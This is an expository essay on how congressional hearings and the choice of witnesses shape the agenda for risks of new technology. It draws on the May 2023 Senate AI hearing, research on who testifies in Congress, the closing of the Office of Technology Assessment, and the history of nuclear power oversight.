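# How expert testimony and congressional hearings set the agenda for the risks of new technology

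## What a hearing is and what it means to set an agenda

At a congressional hearing, a committee of the US House or Senate takes testimony from invited witnesses, usually in public and on the record. Members use hearings to gather information, examine the work of agencies and companies, and show voters and colleagues which problems they take seriously. When the subject is a new technology, the people who build or study it tell members what could go wrong.

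On May 16, 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee met to discuss artificial intelligence. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, opened by playing a recording that imitated his voice. Software trained on his floor speeches had generated the audio, and ChatGPT had written the words. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, spoke next, followed by Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee. Three witnesses then took an oath: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. Each gave a short statement, and the senators asked questions in seven-minute rounds. The printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists thirteen senators as present.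 The session ran for nearly three hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023).

### How a hearing runs

A Senate committee's chair controls its hearing schedule and decides what each hearing is about. A committee may have dozens or hundreds of bills before it, as well as agencies to oversee, and time for only some of them. *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a series of procedural guides from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes how senators choose. They work out what information they need and what points they want to make, then consider whether a hearing is the best way to get that information and make those points. National salience, the president's initiatives, the chair's own interests and the concerns of constituents and interest groups all influence the decision. Nobody has to show that one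 danger is more serious than another. The committee must give the public at least a week's notice of a hearing's date, place and subject, unless it finds good cause to hold it sooner.

Witnesses testify by invitation. Committee staff look for them in federal agencies, state and local government, universities, companies and interest groups, and often interview them before the chair sends a formal letter. Most people accept, since testifying is a chance to publicize their views. If someone refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear. Committees generally try to hear a range of opinion, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they may also choose only witnesses who hold particular points of view. Staff may schedule a celebrity to speak when the appearance will draw the most coverage, or order the speakers so that one can answer another. At the May 2023 hearing,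 Marcus, the only witness from outside a large company, spoke last.

Under a rule that dates from the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970, a majority of a committee's minority-party members can require the chair to hear witnesses of their choosing on at least one day of a hearing. (The Senate Appropriations Committee is exempt.) They seldom invoke it. In the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025), Christopher Davis calls the rule a "backstop" because the two parties' staffs normally negotiate the witness list in advance, and the majority invites people whom the minority proposes. Davis cites only a handful of House cases in which the minority insisted on its extra day, among them a 2005 hearing on renewing the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law passed after the September 11 attacks. Even then, the chair picks the date and place, decides whether the witnesses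 appear singly or together, and can hold them to the announced subject, so the minority cannot use the rule to put a new subject before the committee.

Senate witnesses generally submit a written statement at least a day before they appear. The Senate Judiciary Committee also asks for a curriculum vitae. In the House, nongovernmental witnesses must disclose federal grants and contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) explains that this disclosure helps members evaluate what a witness tells them. Staff read the statements, summarize them and draft questions.

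The oral statement is a short version of the written one. Altman's written statement fills about thirteen pages of the printed record, and his oral statement fills fewer than two. Committees often hold witnesses to about five minutes, a limit that comes from their own practice because neither chamber's rules fix a length. House rules separately give each member five minutes to question each witness.

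Senators usually ask questions in order of seniority, alternating between the parties, though some committees let them go in order of arrival. Senate rules set no time limit on questioning, but several committees have adopted a five-minute limit, and Blumenthal's subcommittee used seven minutes. Senators use their turns to clarify what a witness has claimed, get a commitment on the record, or make their own point with questions their staff have written.

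Senate committees must post a transcript or recording online within 21 business days, according to the Congressional Research Service, and they usually print a full volume later. The volume for the May 2023 hearing, published in 2024, runs to more than 1,480 pages, and the spoken proceedings take up the first 56. The rest includes written questions that senators sent afterwards and the witnesses' replies. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is not on the attendance list, questioned Altman this way. Blumenthal also added letters and reports from others who did not testify, including the Association for Computing Machinery, the advocacy group Public Knowledge and the AI company Stability AI. One report, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, takes up more than 1,200 pages. It is easier for an outside group to get its argument into the record than to get senators to discuss it.

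### Four purposes, with or without a bill

The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) divides hearings by purpose. At legislative hearings, members gather information for a law they may write. At oversight hearings, they review how agencies are carrying out existing law and spending public money. Investigative hearings concern alleged wrongdoing by officials or private parties, and witnesses are more likely to appear under subpoena and under oath. Only the Senate holds confirmation hearings, where senators question the president's nominees for high office.

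The types overlap, and a hearing's title can be misleading. The May 2023 session was titled "Oversight of A.I.", but no agency official testified, and Blumenthal introduced it as the first of a series "intended to write the rules of AI." Researchers who count hearings therefore need their own definitions. The Lugar Center's *Category Descriptions*, written for an index of congressional oversight, classifies a hearing as legislative if it relates directly to legislation, including legislation still being planned. It classifies a hearing as fact-finding if members hear from experts or representatives of some group about the state of the world and no executive-branch witness testifies. A coder could defend either label for the May 2023 hearing.

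A simpler test is whether the hearing is about a specific bill. *Hearings on the Hill* (Ban, Park and You) separates referral hearings, which a committee holds on a bill sent to it, from nonreferral hearings, which explore a subject with no bill attached. It argues that a chair who has not yet publicly backed a bill is freer to learn and has some incentive to look for experts. Once a bill exists, the majority has a position to defend and tends to use witnesses to build support for it. The hearing with Altman was a nonreferral hearing.

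A committee can hold a hearing before anyone has drafted a bill, and it does not have to write one afterwards or use the testimony if it does. Some testimony does end up in drafts. At a hearing in September 2023, Blumenthal, the chair, told witnesses that he could go down his legislative framework and "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others." But he was thanking the witnesses, and his remark leaves open whether the testimony produced the proposals or supported ideas the senators already had.

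### Attention comes before decision

Lawmakers have limited time and attention, and they cannot act on a problem they have not noticed. Political scientists who study agenda-setting therefore define the agenda as the short list of problems that lawmakers are giving serious attention to at a given time. In *A Failure to Communicate*, Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013) describe the main question as why some issues receive attention and others do not, and with what effect. They distinguish the government's agenda from the public's, which communication scholars have studied since the 1970s by asking how news coverage changes which issues ordinary people think are important. Hearings are a good measure of the government's agenda because a committee that holds a hearing on one subject has chosen it over others.

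Attention is scarce partly because of how government is organized. In their theory chapter in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006), True, Jones and Baumgartner borrow a distinction from Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organizations make decisions when they can take in only so much information. Government as a whole can handle thousands of issues at once because it divides them among small communities of specialists. The specialists on farm prices or airport safety, for example, are officials, committee members, companies and advocates whom few outsiders watch. Congress and the president, acting in public view, can take up only a few issues at a time. A problem that moves from the specialists to that public stage gains a larger audience and new participants.

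How people describe a problem affects who takes part in the debate. A frame is an account of what the harm is, who causes it and who should fix it. Tone is a cruder measure. Researchers assign it by coding whether a hearing, a witness or a news story treats a technology mainly as a benefit or mainly as a danger. Two witnesses can share a tone but use completely different frames. For example, both may treat AI as a danger, but one warns that it will destroy jobs and asks for retraining programs, while the other warns that criminals will use it to imitate voices and says companies should pay for the damage.

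Different frames may also point to different committees. A venue is the body that handles an issue, such as a committee, an agency, a court or a state legislature. A committee's jurisdiction is the set of subjects that its chamber's rules entitle it to handle. Because members can most easily claim a problem that falls within their jurisdiction, a change of frame can give a new committee grounds to step in. For example, a witness who describes AI as a legal liability issue gives the Judiciary Committee a claim to it, while one who describes it as a weapons issue gives the armed services committees a claim.

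Attention to a problem can also jump because of a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event such as an accident. Hawley came close to describing one in May 2023, when he said the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier, before the technology had burst into public consciousness. The case is unusual because there had been no accident. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and within a few months many people had tried the technology themselves.

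### Long stability, then abrupt change

In the early 1990s, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones published a theory that combines these elements. They called it punctuated equilibrium, after the idea in evolutionary biology that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. They started from the observation that most policies barely change from year to year while a few change drastically, and that the same institutions produce both patterns.

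Baumgartner and Jones attribute stability to a policy monopoly, in which a small set of specialists and interested parties controls an issue and justifies that control with a favorable, widely accepted frame. (They call a frame a "policy image," a mixture of fact and emotional appeal.) As long as outsiders accept the frame, they have no reason to interfere, and any push for change meets a counter-push. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* compares this to a thermostat, which responds to a falling temperature by turning up the heat. Engineers call this process negative feedback.

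A policy monopoly breaks down when changes in how an issue is framed and where it is decided begin to reinforce each other. Opponents stress a danger that the policy's managers had left out, which gives other politicians and institutions a reason to claim a say. These newcomers mostly favor change and bring opponents an audience that the old venue had denied them, so the critical frame spreads and draws in still more participants, a process of positive feedback. When attention fades, the agencies and rules created in the meantime remain, and policy settles into a new stable pattern. Baumgartner and Jones drew this theory partly from the case of civilian nuclear power.

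A campaign that fails in one venue can succeed in another. Baumgartner and Jones give the example of tobacco, where the breakthrough came outside Congress. Mississippi's attorney general promoted novel legal theories against the industry, others copied them, and this led to a national settlement that cost the companies hundreds of billions of dollars.

Federal crime policy shows why the theory is appealing and why it is hard to test. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called crime the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on crime all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled after inflation between 1969 and 1972. Crime was also rising. Jones and Baumgartner concede that they cannot tell which of the three measures of attention drove the others. They propose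 that each increased the others, which is plausible but makes the contribution of hearings hard to isolate.

Scholars have also disagreed about the press's role in setting the agenda. John Kingdon's 1984 book on agenda-setting, which drew on interviews with people in government, gave the media a small role because those people did. Baumgartner and Jones gave it a much larger one, with coverage sometimes leading official attention and sometimes following it. Wolfe and colleagues treat the press mainly as an amplifier that helps lawmakers pick out some of the many signals they receive and can set the tone for what they do next. Wolfe's own study of bills found that coverage affected how quickly they moved but had no direct effect on whether they passed.

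The same caution applies to hearings. In the theory, an issue must reach the agenda before major change can happen, but opponents can still block or weaken a reform at the decision stage. For a new technology, the remaining questions are how testimony frames the problem, which witnesses gain influence over lawmakers, and whether hearings predict laws.

Most of the evidence on all three is American. Baumgartner and Jones developed their theory from long runs of US data, then worked with colleagues to build public data sets that track hearings, news coverage and laws in comparable categories over about fifty years. Ban and colleagues have since assembled records of 74,077 congressional hearings held from 1961 through 2018, with 731,810 witnesses, or about ten per hearing. Hearings are easier to study because committees must post transcripts and usually print them. Political scientists have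 also applied the theory to European governments, but the United States has unusually many places to take a grievance, with two chambers, dozens of committees and subcommittees, fifty states and active courts. The back-and-forth between frame and venue may well be weaker in a country where a cabinet and its parliamentary majority control most of the agenda.

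## How committees choose their witnesses

Committee staff can ask almost anyone to testify, and the chair has the final say over nearly every witness. Scholars had little systematic evidence of how chairs use that freedom, because most earlier studies covered only a few years or a few subjects. Ban, Park and You (2023), in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, collected the witness lists of 74,082 hearings held between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witnesses, and examined when committees call more of one kind of witness than another.

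### Who gets invited

The lists come from ProQuest Congressional, a commercial database that gives each hearing's title, date, committee and bill numbers along with the witnesses' names and organizations. To sort the organizations, Ban and colleagues assembled more than a million names from lobbying registrations, the employers of political donors, a list of federal agencies, a directory of groups active in Washington and a list of foreign governments. They assigned each name to one of 18 types, matched the names to the witnesses by computer and corrected the matches by hand. About 3 percent of witnesses had no recorded affiliation. A chapter of Ban, Park and You's book *Who Testifies in Congress?* (2024) uses the same 18 types and adds the witnesses' gender. It covers about 24,000 fewer witnesses than the article, probably because it leaves out those with no recorded affiliation.

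Ban and colleagues sorted witnesses by employer because they had no reliable way to sort them by opinion. Scholars can estimate an organization's politics from its campaign donations, but many organizations never donate, and those that do are more conservative on average than those that don't. The data therefore show that a committee heard from an oil company, but not what the company's witness argued. The employer categories are also broad. "Think tank and university" covers both a university physicist and a fellow of a party-aligned policy institute, and "corporation" covers both an AI company's chief executive and an engineer who studies safety there.

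Federal officials, whom the study calls bureaucrats, make up 25 percent of all witnesses and are the largest group throughout the period. State and local governments supply 10.6 percent, Congress itself 9.8 percent, and membership associations such as the Veterans of Foreign Wars 9.4 percent. Corporations account for 8.9 percent, think tanks and universities for 8.5 percent, nonprofit groups for 7.5 percent and trade associations for 6.5 percent. The other ten types, which include unions, farm groups, churches, hospitals, tribes and citizens who speak only for themselves, make up the remaining 14 percent. The mix depends heavily on the committee. Officials dominate in the House committees on armed services, foreign affairs and veterans' affairs, while business has a larger presence in those on agriculture, banking, small business, and energy and commerce. The outcome of a dispute over which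 committee should handle a technology therefore affects who will testify about it.

Congress hears from far fewer witnesses than it used to. The number peaked in the House at 29,665 in the 1977–78 Congress and in the Senate at 17,027 in the 1973–74 Congress. By the end of the data, it had fallen to about a fifth of its late-1970s level. The last two years exaggerate the fall a little because Congress had not yet released all of its recent hearings. To explain the fall, Ban and colleagues point to the number of subcommittees, which grew after a House reform in 1974 and shrank after another in 1995. They also suggest that party leaders took power from committee chairs and that members spent more time raising money, but they do not test these explanations against one another. Over the same decades, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities rose gradually, while the shares from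 membership associations and local governments fell.

### Measuring analytical testimony

Ban and colleagues also studied what different witnesses contribute. They focused on analytical testimony, meaning checkable statements about causes and the effects of policy, because lawmakers need it to write the technical parts of a law. Counting such statements by hand in thousands of transcripts was impractical, so for House hearings from 1997 through 2016 they calculated what share of each witness's words matched one of 134 word stems, such as "estim," "percent," "caus" and "data." They drew the list from a standard dictionary of words about knowing and comparing, from the language members use when asking for information, and from their own additions.

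Officials and researchers scored highest on this measure, and religious representatives and unaffiliated citizens scored lowest. The gap is small. An official who speaks the average 1,923 words at a hearing uses about 32 more of the listed words than an unaffiliated citizen.

The method's weakness is that it counts words without considering their meaning. In the appendix to *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You print the statements that scored highest when they set no minimum length. The top one is a witness's unfinished question: "Well, when you say higher costs, higher costs overall or higher costs". Half of its words are on the method's word list, but it makes no claim. A false statistic would score as well as a true one. The list also includes "bill," "fund" and "need," which officials probably use often simply because they run programs that Congress pays for. Two research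 assistants judged which paragraph sounded more analytical in each of 1,000 pairs, and their judgments had a correlation of 0.6 with the word counts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is close enough for comparing large groups of witnesses, but not for grading a single witness.

The same three scholars, Ban, Park and You, later built a better measure in a working paper, *Bureaucrats in Congress*. Online workers made 43,000 comparisons between pairs of statements, and the scholars trained a set of machine-learning models to reproduce those judgments. On statements held back from training, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the human ones. Officials had scored higher than other witnesses on the earlier measure, but on the new scale, which runs from 0 to 100, officials at legislative hearings average 34.5 and all other witnesses average 37.9. The two averages come from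 different samples, and the officials' sample leaves out the Defense Department, so they do not show which group is more analytical, but they do make it unsafe to assume that fewer officials means less analysis.

The 2024 book, *Hearings on the Hill*, still relies on keywords, but Ban and colleagues checked the measure against House hearings on climate change, where the types of witness who scored high on keywords also cited more research. They also report that testimony is more analytical when more members attend and speak, and less analytical when a committee is more polarized. In the article's appendix, by contrast, attendance and polarization affected how much witnesses said but had no detectable effect on the keyword share. The book and the article agree on the three main results, which concern bills, divided government and the loss of Congress's own technology advisers.

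### What a bill changes

The first of these results comes from about 31,000 hearings of House committees. Ban and colleagues compared hearings with a bill (referral hearings) and without one (nonreferral hearings). They used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much one factor matters while holding others constant. Theirs removed the average differences between committees, subjects and two-year Congresses, so a committee that always hears many officials would not distort the comparison. The table gives the estimates for seven types of witness, alongside those for divided government.

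| Type of witness | Average share of a hearing's witnesses | Change when the hearing is on a bill | Change under divided government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal officials | 34.8% | −7.6 points | −2.6 points |
| Think tanks and universities | 9.3% | −1.9 points | +2.2 points |
| Corporations | 8.1% | −1.6 points | no clear change |
| Membership associations | 7.8% | +3.1 points | no clear change |
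| Congress itself | 7.7% | +6.2 points | +1.0 point |
| Trade associations | 5.7% | +1.9 points | no clear change |
| Labor unions | 2.2% | +0.6 points | −0.4 points |

(Officials average 34.8 percent here, and 25 percent of all witnesses, partly because this average gives a hearing with three witnesses the same weight as one with thirty.)

The pattern fits the argument that a chair is freer to learn before there is a bill to defend. Ban and colleagues suggest that once members are considering a bill, they need to learn who will support it, who will fight it and how it may hurt them at the next election, and large membership groups can tell them. Referral hearings also have about two more witnesses than nonreferral hearings. The article does not discuss the largest increase, which is in witnesses from Congress itself. That type includes support agencies such as the Congressional Budget Office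 and presumably members who speak for their own bills.

Corporations matter most for a new technology because they hold a larger share of the witness seats while members are still working out what the problem is. Trade associations and unions gain share later, when there is legislative text to debate. The May 2023 hearing, which had witnesses from two companies and none from a union, fits this pattern, but one hearing is weak evidence.

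The estimates are limited by how the study identified legislative hearings. With no official label to use, it classified a hearing as oversight if its description contained a word such as "oversight," "review," "impact" or "information," and treated the rest, apart from nominations, as legislative. Some agency reviews must therefore have been counted as legislative. These would usually have had no bill and many officials, which would enlarge the gap between hearings with and without a bill. The rule would also probably have excluded the May 2023 session because its title contained "oversight," although senators were using it to plan legislation.

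### How varied a panel is

Ban and colleagues also measured how mixed each panel was. Their diversity index is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each witness type. It equals the chance that two random picks from the panel would be of different types, if the same person can be picked twice. A panel with only one type of witness scores 0.

The May 2023 hearing had two corporate witnesses and one from a university, so the shares are 2/3 and 1/3. Their squares add up to 5/9, and the index is 1 − 5/9, or 0.44. In January 2024 the same subcommittee held a hearing on AI and journalism with two witnesses from trade associations, one from a company and one professor. The shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, their squares add up to 0.375, and the index is 0.63. The average for the House hearings in the study is 0.54, and a bill raises it by about 0.06.

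By this measure the journalism panel was the more diverse, but the result depends on the categories. For its charts, the article groups the 18 types into nine broader ones and puts corporations and trade associations together under "business." With those nine categories the journalism panel has three business witnesses and one researcher, and its index drops to 0.38. The May 2023 panel stays at 0.44 and becomes the more diverse of the two. Size matters as well, since three witnesses can never score above 0.67 and four can never score above 0.75. (The study allows for this by holding the number of witnesses constant.)

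The index also doesn't measure disagreement. All three business witnesses at the journalism hearing came from the news industry, which had a common interest in how AI companies use its articles. A panel of three computer scientists would score 0 even if they disagreed about everything. The index is useful for following thousands of hearings over decades, but it doesn't reliably show whether any one hearing was balanced.

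### When the other party runs the executive branch

Federal officials know how programs work in practice, but they answer to the president. Ban and colleagues expected committees to call fewer of them under divided government, and found that the officials' share of witnesses falls by 2.6 percentage points. Think tanks and universities gain 2.2 points, and Congress's own witnesses gain about 1. The total number of witnesses and the diversity of types do not change. The officials' share falls by almost 3 points on the subjects the president mentions most in State of the Union speeches, and by about 1.3 points on the rest.

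Ban, Park and You (2025) call the outcome "a deeply politicized flow of information" in *How Congress Gathers Information*, a post about their book on the publisher's blog. The 2.6-point difference is more modest than that phrase suggests. With about ten witnesses at an average hearing, it amounts to one fewer official in every four hearings.

The evidence is also weaker than a sample of 31,000 hearings suggests. Ban and colleagues compared hearings held under the same president, and in the years they cover, only Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama served with a House controlled by their own party and with one controlled by the other party. The estimate therefore depends on what happened after the elections of 1994, 2006 and 2010. In all three cases the opposing party took control later in the presidency, so the regression cannot separate partisan distrust from anything else that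 changes as an administration ages.

Officials who do testify may also hold back. Using the newer measure of analytical testimony, Ban and colleagues found that under divided government, officials scored about 3 percent lower at House legislative hearings and about 5 percent lower at oversight hearings. Political appointees and career civil servants did not differ. Other witnesses' scores at legislative hearings showed no clear drop, which suggests that the cause lies with the executive branch and not with a general decline in the quality of hearings. They conclude that officials choose to share less with a Congress run by the other party. It is at least as plausible that officials have less opportunity to explain anything because they are fending off hostile questions. They also speak more often at legislative hearings under divided government, presumably because members ask them more questions.

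### The closing of the Office of Technology Assessment

For 23 years Congress had its own staff of experts on new technology. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study emerging technologies and report on the choices they posed, without recommending any of them. By the office's own account, about 200 people wrote its reports. Two-thirds were professional researchers, and 58 percent of those researchers had doctorates when the office closed. Committees could request a study, but individual members could not. The staff also helped committees sort through competing experts.

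Republicans won the House in the 1994 elections after promising to shrink the government, and in 1995 their leaders ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment and cut committee staff. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, later recalled that members had expected committee hearings and Congressional Research Service reports to do the office's work, according to the American Institute of Physics. If Holt was right, we would expect the committees that had used the office most to have started inviting more outside experts.

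Ban and colleagues estimated the effect of the closing with a difference-in-differences design. They compared how two groups changed over the same period, one that the closing should have affected strongly and one that it should have affected little, and subtracted one change from the other. This cancels out whatever affected both groups equally. A simple comparison of the years before and after 1995 would mislead, because much else changed in Congress that year.

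The strongly affected group was two House committees, Energy and Commerce, and Science, Space, and Technology, which had requested 55 reports in 1990–95. The other committees, including Small Business, which had requested one report, formed the comparison group. Between 1987–88 and 1995–96, the share of witnesses who came from think tanks and universities rose by about 1 percentage point in the comparison group and fell by about 3.5 points in the two committees that had relied on the office. The estimated effect is the difference, a reduction of 4.6 points. The estimated reduction was 1.7 points in 1997–98 and 3.7 points in 1999–2000. Researchers had made up 7.3 percent of witnesses on average before the reform, so even the smallest estimate is a loss of almost a quarter.

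The design is valid only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends had the office survived. Ban and colleagues could not observe that, but they found no gap opening between the groups in the years before 1995. The two committees also called about two fewer witnesses per hearing in 1995–96, compared with the others, but that effect faded.

The result rests on only two committees, however, so anything else that happened to both in 1995, such as new chairs with different interests, could have produced it. The usual tests of statistical significance also tend to overstate confidence when so few cases are affected. Staff cuts hit every committee that year, and Ban and colleagues suggest them as the reason the two committees could not make up for the lost advice. The study may therefore have measured the combined effect of losing the office and losing the people who might have replaced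 it. Its outcome also counts everyone from a think tank or university, whatever their subject, so it does not show directly how many scientists and engineers stopped coming. Despite these problems, Ban, Park and You (2024) stand by the finding in their book chapter *Congressional Capacity and the Search for Specialized Information*. It is good evidence against the expectation that hearings would fill the gap.

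The idea of an assessment office came partly from hearings. At a 2019 hearing of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, its chair, Eddie Bernice Johnson, traced the idea to a series of hearings that one of the committee's subcommittees had organized from the mid-1960s. Congress has since rebuilt part of the lost capacity at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* counts 16 technology assessments by the Government Accountability Office between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140.

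### Other records of who testifies

Three other collections cover some of the same material, and each has a different gap. The longest is the hearings series of the Policy Agendas Project, which grew out of the work of Baumgartner and Jones. Its current version, *Congressional Hearings* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025), covers all congressional hearings since 1946, including those of subcommittees, task forces and joint committees. Researchers can use it to see when a subject first came up, how many hearings followed and which committee held them. It contains nothing about witnesses, so Ban and colleagues had to build their own data and then add the project's subject codes.

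The House Witness Database contains more than 435,000 witnesses at more than 42,500 House hearings, according to the Levin Center, which studies congressional oversight. It doesn't cover the Senate, so it cannot show whether that chamber behaves differently. Outsiders also have trouble checking it because Bell and Rackey's *U.S. House of Representatives Witness Database, 1971-2016* draws on ProQuest, and at the company's request they have published only limited data. Ban and colleagues also used ProQuest, but they have deposited the data behind their article in a public archive.

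There is much more detail about social scientists. In *Social scientists' testimony before Congress in the United States between 1946-2016*, Maher, Seguin and colleagues searched 879,960 testimonies for people with advanced degrees in economics, political science, psychology, sociology or anthropology. Affiliations were not enough to identify them, so the search also used the names of well-known scholars. More than half of the name matches were other people. The final count was 15,506 testimonies by social scientists, or 1.8 percent of the total. Economists testified more than four times as often as political scientists and more than ten times as often as sociologists.

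The organizations that social scientists represented changed over time. Think tanks began to appear among them in the 1960s and became much more prominent after 2000, while the total number of witnesses was falling. In all, social scientists testified 1,884 times for 154 think tanks. Maher and colleagues warn that a think tank's interests may shape what its experts say. In foreign policy, for example, many institutes depend on money from the Defense Department and others with a stake in American military dominance, and they seldom question that dominance. The data cover only appearances, so they do not show whether think tank scholars testify differently from professors or whether anyone took their advice.

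The dataset would give a skewed picture of a hearing on technology because it leaves out computer scientists, engineers and lawyers. If it ran to 2023, it would include Gary Marcus, as a psychologist, but not the two witnesses who appeared with him.

None of these collections records who pays the witnesses. Since 2015, the disclosure forms that nongovernmental witnesses file in the House have also covered money from foreign governments. The Investigative Reporting Workshop's *Foreign influence?* used the forms to study House hearings from 2011 to 2018. Think tanks supplied nearly a quarter of the witnesses at the Foreign Affairs Committee and nearly 29 percent at the Budget Committee. Witnesses from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, testified most often, 122 times. The reporters could find no public form for 94 think tank witnesses who appeared after the foreign-funding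 rule took effect, and they could not tell whether the witnesses had never filed one or the committees had never posted it.

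## How new witnesses and new committees changed the debate on nuclear power

In 1946 Congress gave a single committee control over nearly all its work on nuclear energy, and in 1977 it abolished that committee. Over those three decades, scientists and engineers who doubted that reactors were safe went from rarely testifying at hearings to testifying regularly, and half a dozen other committees took up the subject. Baumgartner and Jones built their theory partly on this case, so it illustrates the theory well but is not an independent test of it.

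### One committee in charge

Congress was arguing over which committees should handle atomic energy before there was a nuclear industry. In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, the Truman administration backed a War Department bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy. The House sent the bill to its Military Affairs Committee. Several senators objected to doing the same because it would suggest that atomic energy was only for war. The Senate instead set up a special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to run the whole program and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, to oversee it.

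The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) examined the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a possible model for overseeing the intelligence agencies. By statute, every bill that was primarily about atomic energy went to the Joint Committee. It sent the same bill to both chambers, and if they passed different versions, its own members negotiated the compromise. It averaged about 20 staff when the law limited most committees to ten. From 1954 it could classify information itself. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", while other committees could not see the restricted data. Stuart Symington learned how many atomic weapons the military had only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971, when he had already served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years.

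A committee that controls the facts about an issue can also control how people see it. In a 1961 study of the Joint Committee, Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal called its "positive sense of mission" its most important trait. The members wanted more reactors, sooner, and often pushed a cautious Atomic Energy Commission to go faster. Green and Rosenthal also noticed that few other members of Congress knew much about the subject, and that Congress almost always followed the Joint Committee when its members were united. The committee settled many questions in private. *The peculiar politics of nuclear power* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1982) describes basic decisions that officials made behind closed doors and then announced.

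The promotional frame was strongest after 1954, when a new Atomic Energy Act let private companies own reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission now had to both encourage the industry and police its safety. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones 1991), the proposal for their book on agendas, uses the phrase to sum up the national mood of the mid-1950s. Danger came up at hearings, but the Joint Committee treated it as an obstacle to investment. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission gave the committee an estimate that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and injure 43,000. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which made companies more willing to build by capping what they would have to pay after an accident.

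### The first dissenters

The earliest serious dispute over a reactor's safety began inside the government. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission's own safety advisers doubted that anyone knew enough to approve an experimental reactor planned near Detroit. The Commission approved it anyway. Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, objected mainly that the Commission had kept information from Congress. Labor unions sued and eventually lost in the Supreme Court. In 1957 the Joint Committee, though devoted to building reactors, had Congress require public hearings on reactor licenses and publication of the safety advisers' reports. Future opponents could use the hearings to fight new reactors.

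Scientists also aired doubts about radiation at the Joint Committee's 1957 hearings on fallout from weapons tests. Witnesses discussed whether radiation has a threshold, a dose below which it does no harm. The 2,216-page record contains only one or two sharp exchanges between witnesses and members. The dispute was then over bombs, not power plants, but if there is no threshold, the small amounts of radiation that a reactor releases in normal operation must also do some harm.

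John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at the Livermore laboratory in California, which the Atomic Energy Commission funded, calculated that if every American received the average dose that federal guidelines allowed, about 32,000 more people would eventually die of cancer each year. This is their best-known estimate, and their earlier ones were lower. They presented their case to Edmund Muskie's Senate subcommittee on air and water pollution in November 1969 and to the Joint Committee early in 1970. Commission officials answered that actual exposure from power plants was a tiny fraction of the guideline, which was true. Gofman and Tamplin replied that in that case the government could lower the limit. In 1971 the Commission proposed design rules that would hold the dose to a plant's neighbors to roughly one percent of the old limit.

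Their testimony may not have been the only cause of the change, because Minnesota was pressing for stricter limits over the same period. The state had tried to impose its own limits on the Monticello plant, but the courts held that only the federal government could regulate radiation from reactors. The ruling favored the Atomic Energy Commission, which still made concessions on the limits. Nobody can say how much of this was due to the Senate witnesses and how much to Minnesota, but the Joint Committee did not decide who would speak in either place.

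A dispute over emergency cooling did more damage to the Commission's reputation. If a large pipe breaks, a reactor needs a backup supply of water to keep its fuel from melting. Small-scale tests of such systems went badly in 1971. At long rule-making hearings in 1972 and 1973, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at MIT, questioned the Commission's experts, and some scientists from the Commission's own laboratories admitted to doubts. The Federation of American Scientists (1975) complained that the Commission had relied on computer models and had never completed an experimental test of the system. It quoted an expert committee's finding that no existing model adequately described how water would flow through a reactor in an emergency.

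An agency held these hearings, so counts of congressional hearings leave out one of the main places where new witnesses appeared. The outcry over the agency's hearings led the Joint Committee to schedule public hearings on reactor safety in 1973, and critics such as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader testified. In February 1976 the committee heard from three engineers who had just resigned from General Electric, a leading reactor manufacturer, because they no longer believed that its reactors were safe. By then the committee was letting its opponents speak, but it was already losing control of the subject.

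### How the Joint Committee lost the subject

The Joint Committee's legal monopoly covered bills that were primarily about atomic energy, so a broader law could affect reactors without going through the committee. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, came from the committees that handled natural resources. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. When opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, a federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that the Atomic Energy Commission had not taken the law seriously enough. The Commission had to redo much of its licensing work, and approvals slowed for more than a year.

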